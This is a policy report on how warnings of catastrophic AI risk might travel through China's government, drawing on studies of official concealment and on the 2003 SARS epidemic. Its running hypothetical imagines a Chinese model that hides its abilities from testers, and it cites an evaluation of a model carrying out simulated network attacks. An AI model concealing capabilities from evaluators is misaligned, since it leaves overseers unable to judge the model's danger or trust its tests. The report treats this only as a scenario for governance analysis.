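# How China's government might respond to credible evidence of catastrophic AI risk

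## How warnings reach China's leaders, and what counts as a decisive response

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. Loss of control (失控) means AI acting outside human command. Chinese texts use the term both for a misbehaving AI agent (a system that uses tools and software to carry out tasks by itself) and for a threat to human survival, so an official who uses it could mean either. The Chinese government's response matters abroad too, because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, and give many of them away.

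In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, though estimates of the gap varied with who measured it. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, came third in the world in July on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent. The measured gap depended partly on the test questions. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that when Artificial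 Analysis moved 60 per cent of its index to private tests or hidden answers and gave more weight to agents' work, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download, run and alter, grew from 3 points to 12. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found them in wide use across the American economy.

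Beijing could not recall a dangerous model of this kind after release. Users who run one themselves can also bypass its safeguards, as CAISI noted in assessing another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. An order to stop would also have to reach many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, including a food-delivery company, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest among three firms.

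### Who decides

Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the top party leadership in Beijing known as the Centre, hold final authority. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, oversees the ministries and issues the major development plans. Under Xi, power has shifted from the cabinet to the party. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), Xi moved decisions from government bodies to party commissions and consulted less than earlier leaders did.

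Several ministries below those commissions share responsibility for AI. The policy analyst Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that almost all of China's AI regulations come from these ministries, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. Sheehan warns that outsiders can only partly see how the main actors deal with one another, and describes them roughly as follows.

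| Body | Part in AI policy | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among ministries | Li Qiang and the vice premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
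| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on where the science is going; funds large projects | Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work | Vice premier Zhang Guoqing |

The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, is involved in testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities, and the Ministry of Public Security covers policing. China also has a rough counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that began work in February 2025. Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond what its members already had.

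Several Chinese agencies share authority over AI. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, for example, also carries the names of the CAC, the NDRC, the education ministry and others. A finding that a model can break into computer networks could plausibly fall within the remit of four of these bodies, and it's not obvious which of them would have to act on it.

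Provinces and cities carry out central policy, and they have their own stake in the AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how local governments joined the central government in speeding up AI development between 2017 and early 2020, a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation.

### The path of a warning

Suppose researchers at a company in Shenzhen find that their new model hides its abilities from testers. They tell their managers, and the managers tell the city government.

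City officials have two ways to pass the matter on. Since 1949, local authorities have had to report emergencies to the central government and ask for its approval on key decisions. A second, more regular channel dates from 1985. Provincial party offices, the state news agency Xinhua and a set of "direct report points", some of them universities, send information every day to the Central General Office, which edits it for the leadership. Zhao (2022) reconstructed this system in *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* from interviews with eighteen officials, scholars and university administrators, a small group reached through personal contacts.

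The warning can stop even at this early stage. Zhao found that local governments have long prevented information officers from reporting problems to Beijing, so often that the Central General Office's own journal lists this among the system's main obstacles. One scholar told Zhao that local officials may suggest leaving certain subjects alone. A city that had courted the Shenzhen company could easily justify holding the warning back by saying that the fault was technical and the engineers were working on it.

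Local officials are under pressure to send information up, too. Beijing ranks local party committees by the information they supply, and the committees pass the pressure down. Yinchuan, a regional capital in the north-west, required at least 20 items a month from every department. An item earned 5 points if the city's information office accepted it, 25 if the Central General Office did, and 30 if a central leader wrote an instruction on it. Such points reward reports that leaders want to read, but it's less clear that they would reward a report that embarrasses the city's own leaders.

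The company might go to a ministry instead. Zhao reports that critics inside the system complain that ministries' research institutes slant information towards their ministry's interests. With AI, the slant could be unintentional, since each ministry would see the part of the problem it is responsible for. According to Sheehan, the CAC concentrated for most of the past five years on "content security", the political risk in what models write, and turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and agents only in the last two or so. Officials there might well understand a finding that a model is deceptive, but officials in charge of industrial applications could treat the same finding as a product defect.

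To get further, the finding has to become an internal report (内参, *neican*), a restricted-circulation document for officials. It runs to about 6,000 words at most, sets out a problem, proposes a solution and names who should act. It doesn't have to include supporting evidence or detailed analysis. That makes it quick to read, but it's a serious weakness when the claim is about hidden behaviour in a model, because a leader cannot easily tell a solid experiment from a shaky one. Few others will be able to check. The more secret an internal publication is, the fewer people read it, as The China Story explains, and top-secret material goes mainly to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries.

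Zhao found that leaders tolerate franker criticism in these secret reports than in public, and that an author whose report displeases a leader mostly risks getting no reply. But the rewards favour subjects that leaders already care about. Some institutions paid up to 100,000 yuan, about a year's academic salary in 2018, for a report on which a Standing Committee member had commented. The number of reports that universities counted through a humanities and social sciences network rose from 8,166 in 2011 to 25,805 in 2019. Natural scientists joined the system later, if Zhao's reading of the 2020 reforms is right.

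A leader's written instruction (批示, *pishi*) is what moves the bureaucracy. It is a note on a document that conveys the leader's attitude, can approve a course of action and often names who should carry it out. China Media Project's *Written Comments* reports that the matter then takes priority, and lists three sources of documents that receive such notes: internal party and government channels, think tanks and universities, and letters from the public. The "core leader" writes on perhaps one in a hundred of the reports that reach the Central General Office, based on an official's account to Zhao that tens of thousands arrive each year and the leader writes on a few hundred.

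Even a written instruction from top leaders may have little effect. One scholar in Zhao's study had two reports that received instructions. The first instruction named an official to receive the report and a department to deal with it, and an investigation quickly followed. The second asked "relevant departments" to study the matter, and almost nothing happened. Our Shenzhen finding could likewise reach top leaders and lead only to a request for study.

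Eminent scientists can skip most of these stages. In March 1986 four members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to the party's Central Committee urging a national effort in advanced technology. Deng Xiaoping wrote on the letter that the decision should be swift, more than 200 experts spent about six months on a plan, and the leadership approved what became the 863 Program. Wang describes this case and five others, including an Antarctic station, a bankruptcy law and price reform, in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*. They show that a good argument from the right people can shift national policy quickly. However, the 1986 scientists were asking for more of something the leadership wanted, all six cases are successes, and none concerns a hazard from a new technology.

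The Politburo may also take up the subject in a study session, where it hears from invited experts or officials and Xi sets the line. The translators of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) note that such sessions take place roughly every six weeks. The 20th session, in April 2025, was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. At the 2025 session, Xi called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, sees such sessions as a way to inform leaders and to show the bureaucracy what Xi wants. Others in the forum doubted how much would change. Helen Toner observed that the official summary did not mention large language models, and two researchers from the consultancy Concordia AI thought it unclear whether the signal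 would speed up standards work that agencies had already scheduled. Because the two AI sessions were more than six years apart, study sessions look like a poor way to deliver urgent news, and a leader who was really alarmed would presumably write an instruction first.

### Kinds of warning and levels of response

How far a warning gets should depend partly on what lies behind it. Five forms of evidence recur in the Chinese record:

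- Expert argument: specialists reason that a danger exists before it has done harm. In 2025 more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for the United Nations to set "red lines" for AI.
- Test result: somebody measures a dangerous ability or behaviour under controlled conditions. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.
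- Incident abroad: the danger appears in another country, as with the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011.
- Incident at home without mass harm: something goes visibly wrong in China and few people suffer, as when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.
- Mass harm at home: many people in China die or fall ill, as in the SARS epidemic of 2003.

Test results are the most ambiguous of these. In the evaluation that showed Kimi K3 attacking a network by itself, it completed 17 of 32 steps, well behind American models, which completed 28.5 on average. A reader in Beijing could take that as a warning, as reassurance, or as a reason to catch up.

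Government action falls on a scale of four levels:

- Statement: leaders acknowledge the danger in words. Xi did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in what Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.
- Non-binding guidance: an official body recommends precautions. The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is of this type; the index in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* dates version 3.0 to 14 September 2026.
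- Binding rule: companies must comply. The CAC makes developers register certain models and test them before deployment.
- Halt or national mobilisation: the state stops an activity or turns the whole country to fighting a danger, as when it closed off the city of Wuhan in January 2020.

A response is decisive if it both reaches one of the upper two levels and bears on the danger. A duty to label AI-generated pictures is binding but would do nothing about a model that evades its operators. The 863 Program was a mobilisation of sorts, but its purpose was to get more technology. The lower levels still matter because guidance can be an early draft of a rule. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats the three agencies' joint opinions on AI agents as this kind of guidance, and Sheehan describes TC260 turning the risk list in the previous version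 of its framework into technical standards. China usually issues binding rules for one technology at a time, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains, while the comprehensive AI laws drafted by scholars have no legal force.

Forecasters and China specialists disagree about which warnings would produce which response, and their views fall into four groups. Some think Beijing would act early, on argument or test results alone, because the party prizes control and would not tolerate a technology that escapes it. Others think it would act late and then very hard, once harm at home had become impossible to hide. A third group expects leaders to treat warnings as a matter of rivalry and security, and to ask who gains from them before asking whether they are true. The fourth expects Beijing to respond with words and light rules, whatever the evidence, so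 that the industry can keep growing.

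## Statistical studies and field experiments on how bad news travels upward

In China, leaders at each level of government decide the careers of those one level below. A province judges its city leaders against targets for growth, public order and, since 2005, the environment, and it gets much of its information from the cities themselves. Reporting a serious problem gives the province a reason to promote somebody else, and a city leader who keeps quiet often loses nothing until the problem comes out some other way.

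If officials at every level reason like this, the Centre hears about a growing danger late, and policy doesn't change in the meantime. By the time the danger is too big to hide, leaders have years of neglect to make up for and nobody has the power to slow them down. Political scientists call this pattern of long periods of little change followed by sudden jumps "punctuated equilibrium". They first described it in the United States, where they attributed the lack of change mainly to opponents who can block it. In *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, Chan and Zhao (2016) argue that the cause in China is different, because leaders there can change policy easily but have pushed aside most of the people who would tell them it was failing.

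Fragmented authority probably makes the inaction worse. *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy decisions, describes a state in which ministries and provinces of equal rank cannot give one another orders. They have to bargain, and a deadlock can last until somebody above them breaks it. Those superiors are also the furthest from the original problem. The same seems true of AI policy.

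### A test on provincial budgets

Chan and Zhao tested their idea on the budgets of 28 provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. For each region they took the share of the budget that went to each category of spending, *p*, and computed how much that share changed from one year to the next:

*d* = 100 × (*p* this year − *p* last year) / *p* last year

If governments adjusted their spending a little each year as conditions changed, the values of *d* would form a bell curve. If they ignored most problems and then made sudden, large changes, the curve would have a tall spike of tiny changes and a few enormous ones on either side. A statistic called L-kurtosis measures this shape, and it rises from 0.123 for a bell curve towards 1 as the spike and the extremes grow.

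The Chinese regions averaged 0.87. In Chan and Zhao's comparison democracies, national budgets ranged from 0.37 in the United Kingdom to 0.54 in the United States. Hong Kong was at 0.71 between 1946 and 1985 and at 0.49 over the next two decades, when its politics had become more open.

Chan and Zhao also expected regions with more visible discontent to adjust their budgets more often and less sharply, because leaders there get more warnings. They ranked the regions by labour disputes per head and found a correlation of −0.276, which means that in a random pair of regions, the one with more disputes has the smoother budget about 64 per cent of the time. The effect is modest, the sample is only 28 regions, and labour disputes are a rough measure of the information leaders receive. Provinces with many disputes may instead have smoother budgets because their budget offices are better.

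The budget test fits the view that Beijing acts late and then very hard, but does not prove it. A provincial budget can jump because local leaders have just discovered a problem, or because the central government has ordered every province to spend more on something. Chan and Zhao accept that ignorance may not be the only cause of these jumps.

### When machines took over the reporting

Air pollution data give a much cleaner measure of how local officials report bad news. Until about 2013, city environmental bureaus collected their own readings and sent them to the central authorities, who did not validate them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or record lower numbers. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time. The deadline was January 2013 for the first group of cities and January 2014 for the second.

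In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, switched to automated monitoring. They used PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the cities kept the same instruments for measuring it. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch, and stayed up. Satellite readings of haze showed no such jump, so the air had not changed and the old reports must have left out about a third of the pollution.

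Some cities hid far more pollution than others. Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33. In 12, the gap was more than 75 micrograms. Underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, so Beijing's data were least accurate for the most polluted places.

Automation did not end the cheating. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the environment ministry transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by awarding other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

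After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air while satellites recorded no change, and regulators took fewer actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of what outsourcing had achieved in those cities. They found the effect only where city leaders would be 57 or younger at the next National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion. That age limit is hard to explain without the career motive.

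Local governments also inflate economic growth. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the growth figures of 292 cities between 2011 and 2019 with satellite measurements of their brightness at night. The cities overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. After a city began publishing economic news on the social media platform WeChat, the exaggeration shrank by about half a point on average, though the statistical evidence for that average is weak. It shrank in cities where many residents sued the government or wrote to its message boards, but grew where few did. Publishing figures seems to reduce exaggeration only when people outside the government are able and willing to check them.

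### What one prefecture left out

In December 2014, somebody published the leaked email archive of the propaganda department of a prefecture in south-central China, the level between province and county. The department's duties included collecting online complaints and reporting them to the province. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used the archive to study how officials choose which warnings to pass on, since it showed both what the officials knew and what they told their superiors.

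Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them up, or 42 per cent. Who stood accused made a large difference:

- Of 78 complaints about wrongdoing by the prefecture's own government, it sent up 17, or 22 per cent.
- Of 187 about counties where the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked, it sent up 71, or 38 per cent.
- Of 136 about counties without such ties, it sent up 68, or half.

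The department told provincial officials that a police chief in one county had tortured suspects, but not that city management officers in another county had beaten people outside a government building. The pattern held when Pan and Chen controlled for how many people a complaint affected, whether it came from personal experience and whether the province had to deal with it.

The officials mostly omitted information rather than falsifying it. Omission is also safer, because a department that sends a report every few days has formally done its duty, even if the reports are incomplete. The head of a prefecture's propaganda department has little reason to embarrass the prefecture's leaders, because any promotion depends on them.

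Complaints that affected several households were much less likely to be passed upward than those that affected one. This would be worrying if it held generally, but only about 5 per cent of the complaints affected a single household, so the comparison rests on few cases.

This evidence comes from one email account in one prefecture. Officials there also telephoned and met their superiors, who may have learned of the missing complaints through those channels. Pan and Chen reply that this should have made concealment riskier, and the department concealed complaints anyway. They estimate that between 20 and 83 per cent of Chinese prefectures have similar career incentives, so this prefecture could be typical or fairly unusual.

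Local newspapers aren't a reliable alternative source of bad news. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that they underreport corruption scandals about senior officials from their own province, even though readers are more interested in those scandals. They underreport more when the official is well connected.

### How the losses add up over several levels

Nobody has followed a set of warnings from a city to the Politburo, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the losses. The Shenzhen researchers' finding has to pass from the company to the city, then to the province, and then to the Centre. If its chances of passing the three steps are *a*, *b* and *c*, its chance of reaching the Centre is *a* × *b* × *c*.

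Pan and Chen's rates can substitute for the unknown rates: 50 per cent if the people with the information have no stake in it, 38 per cent if they have ties to whoever is at fault, and 22 per cent if they are at fault themselves.

| Situation | Company to city | City to province | Province to Centre | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a stake | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| The company is at fault and the city has ties to it | 22% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
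| All three are at fault | 22% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

Even without any concealment, seven in eight warnings are lost because busy officials pass on only some of what they receive. Self-interest can reduce a warning's chance of arriving from one in eight to one in a hundred. Repeating the warning helps less than sending it directly. In the middle case, where each warning has about a 4 per cent chance, five independent warnings would have about a 19 per cent chance that at least one arrives. A single warning sent straight to Beijing, with only one step to pass, would have a 50 per cent chance.

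The absolute numbers are not very reliable. They come from complaints about land, fees and local police, and an official might well forward a warning of mass death to avoid being blamed for withholding it. On the other hand, the calculation treats each step as independent, and in practice a city might persuade the province to keep quiet too. The conclusion that losses multiply is more reliable, and it means that removing one level from the reporting chain can matter more than improving the report.

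### What makes officials act on what they know

Officials who have the information do not always act on it. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what prompts them to act by posting a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments. In it, a man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and asked for help getting a minimum-income benefit. Each county received one of four versions at random. The first was the plain request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would work out together what to do. In the third, he threatened to tell higher officials, and in the fourth, he mentioned that he was a longtime party member.

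Of the counties sent the plain request, 32 per cent answered. Hinting at collective action raised that by about 10 percentage points, and threatening to go to superiors raised it by about 8. Mentioning Party membership added 4 points, which could be chance. County officials evidently worry about unrest and about their superiors roughly equally. Still, answering a question about welfare in writing takes very little effort, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same threats would get officials to do something more demanding.

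*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that China's environment ministry collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 large plants, which produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Both regulators and the public can see the readings, yet more than a third of the monitored firms broke the limits at some point in 2019.

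The researchers randomly divided the firms into three groups, and from May to December 2020 volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations. They made no complaints about the first group, complained privately to the regulator or the firm about the second, and posted complaints about the third on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, tagging the local regulator. Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60 per cent and private ones by about 25 per cent, although the wording was nearly the same. When the researchers paid for about ten extra likes and shares on a post, the chance of an on-site inspection rose by nearly 65 per cent.

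The complaints contained no new facts about pollution, but they made public anger visible. Regulators told Buntaine and colleagues that local politicians often gave them unofficial orders not to let enforcement hurt production or jobs. The regulators said they also had to prevent protests, which could end careers. In their published summary, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals turned regulators away from growth and towards avoiding unrest.

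These regulators had hourly data and still let violations pass, which suggests that bad information is only part of the problem. If the Centre behaves as they did, a clear warning about AI could reach every member of the Politburo and lead to only light rules, because the industry is valuable and nobody is protesting. But national leaders may well behave differently, since their incentives differ from those of a city's pollution inspectors.

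### Ways around the filter

China's leaders know that officials hide things, so they have built many channels that bypass them. Citizens submit more than 10 million cases a year to petition offices, by letter or in person. An environmental hotline and website received 1.86 million complaints between 2017 and 2019, all visible to every level of government. Central officials make surprise visits, and citizens can report corruption to Beijing through mobile apps. Internal reports serve the same purpose. After SARS, the health authorities built a network through which hospitals report diseases directly to the central government.

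Prefectures also cannot censor national social media. Pan and Chen cite research finding that Weibo posts linking officials to corruption predicted later charges against those officials. Most of the complaints that the prefecture they studied kept from the province stayed online, where the province could have found them if it had looked.

Air pollution is the best case for this side of the argument. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, which made people doubt the official figures because they were usually higher. The government tightened its standards in 2012 and began its "war on pollution" the next year. It spent heavily on automatic monitors and, as VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution* explains, made reducing pollution one of the main criteria for promoting officials. A real-time network now covers 98 per cent of the population.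 The evidence was mass harm at home, which outsiders' measurements had made hard to deny. The government responded with binding rules and then something close to a national mobilisation, four or five years after the first embassy readings.

The channels also have weaknesses. A prefecture's petition office, like its propaganda department, answers mainly to the prefecture's government. Officials sometimes make petitioning harder or riskier. The cities that bought the goodwill of their monitoring firms got around a system that Beijing had designed to prevent interference.

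Beijing built the pollution network after it had decided that pollution mattered and knew what to measure. Chan and Zhao argue that when leaders seek information, they mostly learn more about their existing priorities and rarely discover that those priorities are wrong. If that's right, direct channels would work well for an AI danger that Beijing has already named, such as cyberattacks, and much less well for one it has not thought of.

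### From pollution to AI

A handful of companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai would probably hold the evidence of a dangerous AI model, which in one way makes the central government's task easier. Monitoring 24,620 plants requires a huge system, but officials could visit every leading AI developer within a week or two. A warning from a Beijing company might reach a ministry in only one or two steps, while a complaint from a poor inland county needs four.

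Companies are the first to decide whether evidence of AI risk gets passed upward, and none of these experiments tested companies' willingness to report their own bad news. A manager who learns that a new model deceives its testers has commercial reasons to call the deception a bug.

Concealment would also be harder to detect with AI. Researchers exposed the false pollution and growth figures because haze and city lights are visible from space. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe an unreleased model on a company's own servers. Foreigners can test open-weight models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and those tests may be the closest equivalent to the embassy's air monitor. But they come too late to stop a release, and Beijing might dismiss the results as a rival's propaganda. The embassy's readings were easier to believe because people in Beijing could see the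 haze themselves.

Public pressure on local officials would also be weaker. County officials answered more often when a petitioner hinted at collective action, and pollution inspectors went out more often when a complaint was visibly popular. People who live near a steel plant can smell it and complain, but nobody living nearby would notice a model's hidden abilities, so local officials would feel little pressure until the model had already done some harm.

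## SARS in 2003: concealment, reversal and new rules

The SARS epidemic is the closest example of a warning that outsiders can trace from a city hospital up to the Politburo. Severe acute respiratory syndrome, a new and often deadly pneumonia, infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. For about five months, officials at one level or another withheld the news. Within three weeks in April 2003, the government went from saying the disease was under control to mobilising the country against it.

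### The secret report

The first known patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. In the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the political scientist Yanzhong Huang finds that the health system did fairly well at first. Local health workers noticed a strange disease by mid-December. On 2 January 2003 a team visited Heyuan and diagnosed a viral infection. Experts from the health ministry in Beijing reached Guangdong on 20 January.

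In early December, the World Health Organization (WHO) had already asked about outbreaks there. The ministry replied that it had found 23 influenza cases, in line with a normal season, according to *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008). The answer may have been honest, since ordinary flu was spreading in Guangdong at the same time.

In late January, experts examined patients in the city of Zhongshan and wrote a report, which officials marked top secret. Accounts of what happened next conflict:

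- Huang writes that it went to the provincial health bureau on 27 January and lay unopened for three days, because nobody with the right clearance was available.
- Peterson describes the same three-day wait, but at the ministry in Beijing, after the report arrived on 23 January during the New Year holiday.
- 冯 (2003), in *关于SARS的发展与学术动态*, a chronology by a scholar at a state science association, mentions no delay. The experts finished on 21 January and the province sent out a notice on the 23rd.

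Peterson's version doesn't fit the calendar well, because the lunar new year fell on 1 February. *SARS in Hong Kong*, from the official inquiry by the city's SARS Expert Committee, also dates the report to 23 January, which makes the Chinese chronology more credible on that point. But the chronology's author may have wanted to make Guangdong look good.

The accounts also differ on what the experts understood. Huang writes that they did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious, or call for strict precautions. According to the Chinese chronology, they found it exceptionally infectious, and the notice told hospitals how to diagnose it and why ventilation mattered. Huang's account implies that the experts underestimated the danger, while the chronology implies that Guangdong had a good warning and secrecy kept it from everyone else. Guangdong's officials could not discuss the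 report with other provinces, and *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that they did not share it with the WHO or other governments either.

Chinese law treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke earlier risked prosecution. A 1989 law listed the diseases that officials had to report, but SARS, a new kind of pneumonia, was not on the list.

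### Rumour, a press conference and silence

On 8 February, people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting one another about a fatal flu. Peterson reports more than 125 million such messages in three days. Shops ran out of vinegar, which many people believed would disinfect the air. On 11 February, provincial officials admitted at a press conference to 305 cases and five deaths, while the city government said it had the illness "comprehensively" under control.

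By then Guangdong had required its hospitals to report cases and had standardised treatment. WHO experts praised its measures when they finally reached the province in April. Guangdong's doctors were learning how to handle the disease while doctors in the rest of the country knew almost nothing about it.

Press coverage stopped again on 23 February. The national legislature was due to meet in March to complete a change of leadership. Hu Jintao had become party leader in November and Wen Jiabao was about to become premier, but Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, kept command of the armed forces. Huang attributes the order to stop coverage to provincial propaganda officials. The China scholar Perry Link, in TIME (2003), attributes it to the government's propaganda department, which wanted the legislature's session to go smoothly. If Link means the central department, someone in Beijing already knew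 enough about the outbreak to want coverage of it stopped.

Scientists also had trouble being heard. On 18 February the chief virologist at China's Center for Disease Control (CDC) announced that chlamydia, a bacterium, was the cause, after examining just two samples. Military researchers soon suspected a coronavirus, but Peterson reports that they thought their data too weak to challenge the official view. They confirmed this on 21 March and reported it through the army to the health ministry, which did not publish it. The ministry accepted it only on 9 April, according to the Chinese chronology. Two days later, by Peterson's account, it reprimanded two other researchers for mentioning the coronavirus theory to the press. An AI laboratory whose test results contradicted a ministry's published assessment could plausibly be treated the same way.

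### What Beijing knew

The virus reached Beijing by 2 March, when an army hospital, No. 301, admitted a patient. Its doctors had little information about the disease. Ministry officials soon told hospital heads at a meeting that the city had cases and forbade them to publicise this during the legislature's session. That account comes from Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at No. 301, and TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) confirmed with another physician that officials had ordered them to keep quiet.

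The ministry therefore knew about the outbreak in the capital, but probably not how large it was. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld its figures until mid-April. The city government refused the ministry's help, and the ministry could not force it to accept because the city's party secretary sat on the Politburo, which gave the city's instructions more weight than the ministry's. Officials told GAO that Beijing also had no system for collecting case numbers from its hospitals, which accounted for some of the undercount.

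It is harder to establish what the Centre knew. Huang thinks it safe to assume that the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the vice premier responsible for health about the outbreak in Guangdong, but finds no explicit order from the top leaders before 2 April. On that day Wen chaired a cabinet meeting that relied on the health ministry's briefing and declared the disease under "effective control". Huang concludes that officials in Beijing had deceived the leadership.

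Link is more sceptical, because the same officials may tell the truth in secret reports and lie in public, so the leaders could have known a good deal while the public heard nothing. In *The Crucible of Tragedy*, the military analyst Mulvenon holds Hu and Wen guilty of at least "sins of omission".

Premier Wen Jiabao knew by 7 April that the army was hiding cases. A participant in a meeting at the Chinese CDC that day told an American journalist that Wen had complained about it. The leaders probably knew of the Guangdong outbreak in February and learned only in April how bad the outbreak in Beijing was, but no published document establishes when they knew.

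### Seventeen days in April

On 3 April, Zhang told a televised press conference that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, who was watching, telephoned colleagues and learned that one army hospital, No. 309, had 60 patients, seven of whom had died. Jiang sent these figures to a television station in Beijing and another in Hong Kong. Neither used them, but TIME obtained a signed statement and published it on 8 April. The next day, Jiang said three army hospitals had a total of at least 120 patients, while a deputy health minister said the whole city had 22 and that this number was correct.

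Hospitals kept hiding patients from the WHO's inspectors. TIME's *Tale Of Two Countries* reported that one hospital loaded 31 of them into ambulances and drove them around the city until the visit was over. Another moved 40 into a hotel on its grounds. The inspectors still found unreported cases. In VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (16 April 2003), a member of the team guessed that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases, when the official count was 37.

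On 17 April, Hu presided over a Politburo Standing Committee meeting that ordered officials to stop delaying and covering up reports. The committee had apparently not yet decided to punish anyone senior. Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, notes that Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, received posts on a new SARS task force the next day, and that foreign reporters still expected both at a press conference on the morning of 20 April. Neither came, and a deputy minister announced that the capital had 339 cases (Mulvenon gives 346). The leadership dismissed both men.

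### The mobilisation and its cost

Local governments barely reacted after the cabinet met about SARS on 2 April, but they reacted across the country after the Standing Committee met. Huang attributes the difference to the party's ability to bypass the ministries and signal its priorities forcefully.

On 23 April a national headquarters under Vice Premier Wu Yi took charge of the response. The central government provided 2 billion yuan, about $250 million at the time, and local governments added 7 billion. Patients could get free treatment anywhere in the country. Inspectors went to 26 provinces to look for hidden cases, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Beijing closed its schools, quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May and opened a new SARS hospital with 1,200 military medical staff. Officials in Guangdong mobilized 80 million people to clean houses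 and streets.

New infections fell from late May, and the last two patients at Beijing's main SARS hospital went home on 16 August. GAO credits screening, rapid isolation, infection control in hospitals and quarantine with ending the outbreak across Asia. It is impossible to say how much the street cleaning and village roadblocks added, because China used all these measures at once.

The campaign gave local officials a new reason to overreact, since they now feared seeming lax. Until 2 June, Shanghai quarantined visitors from Beijing for ten days even if they had no symptoms. Residents of a town near Tianjin ransacked a building that they believed would house SARS patients, and police investigated 107 cases of spreading "rumours" by phone or internet. Some officials also kept falsifying figures, now to show success. Huang describes a pattern in which leaders demanded fewer cases and the reported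 numbers then fell.

Huang cites an estimate that SARS cost China 0.7 percentage points of GDP in 2003. The legal scholar deLisle (2004) reports in *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* that, by some assessments, the economy shrank in the second quarter. But the damage was brief, and over the full year the economy still grew by more than 7 per cent and foreign investment rose.

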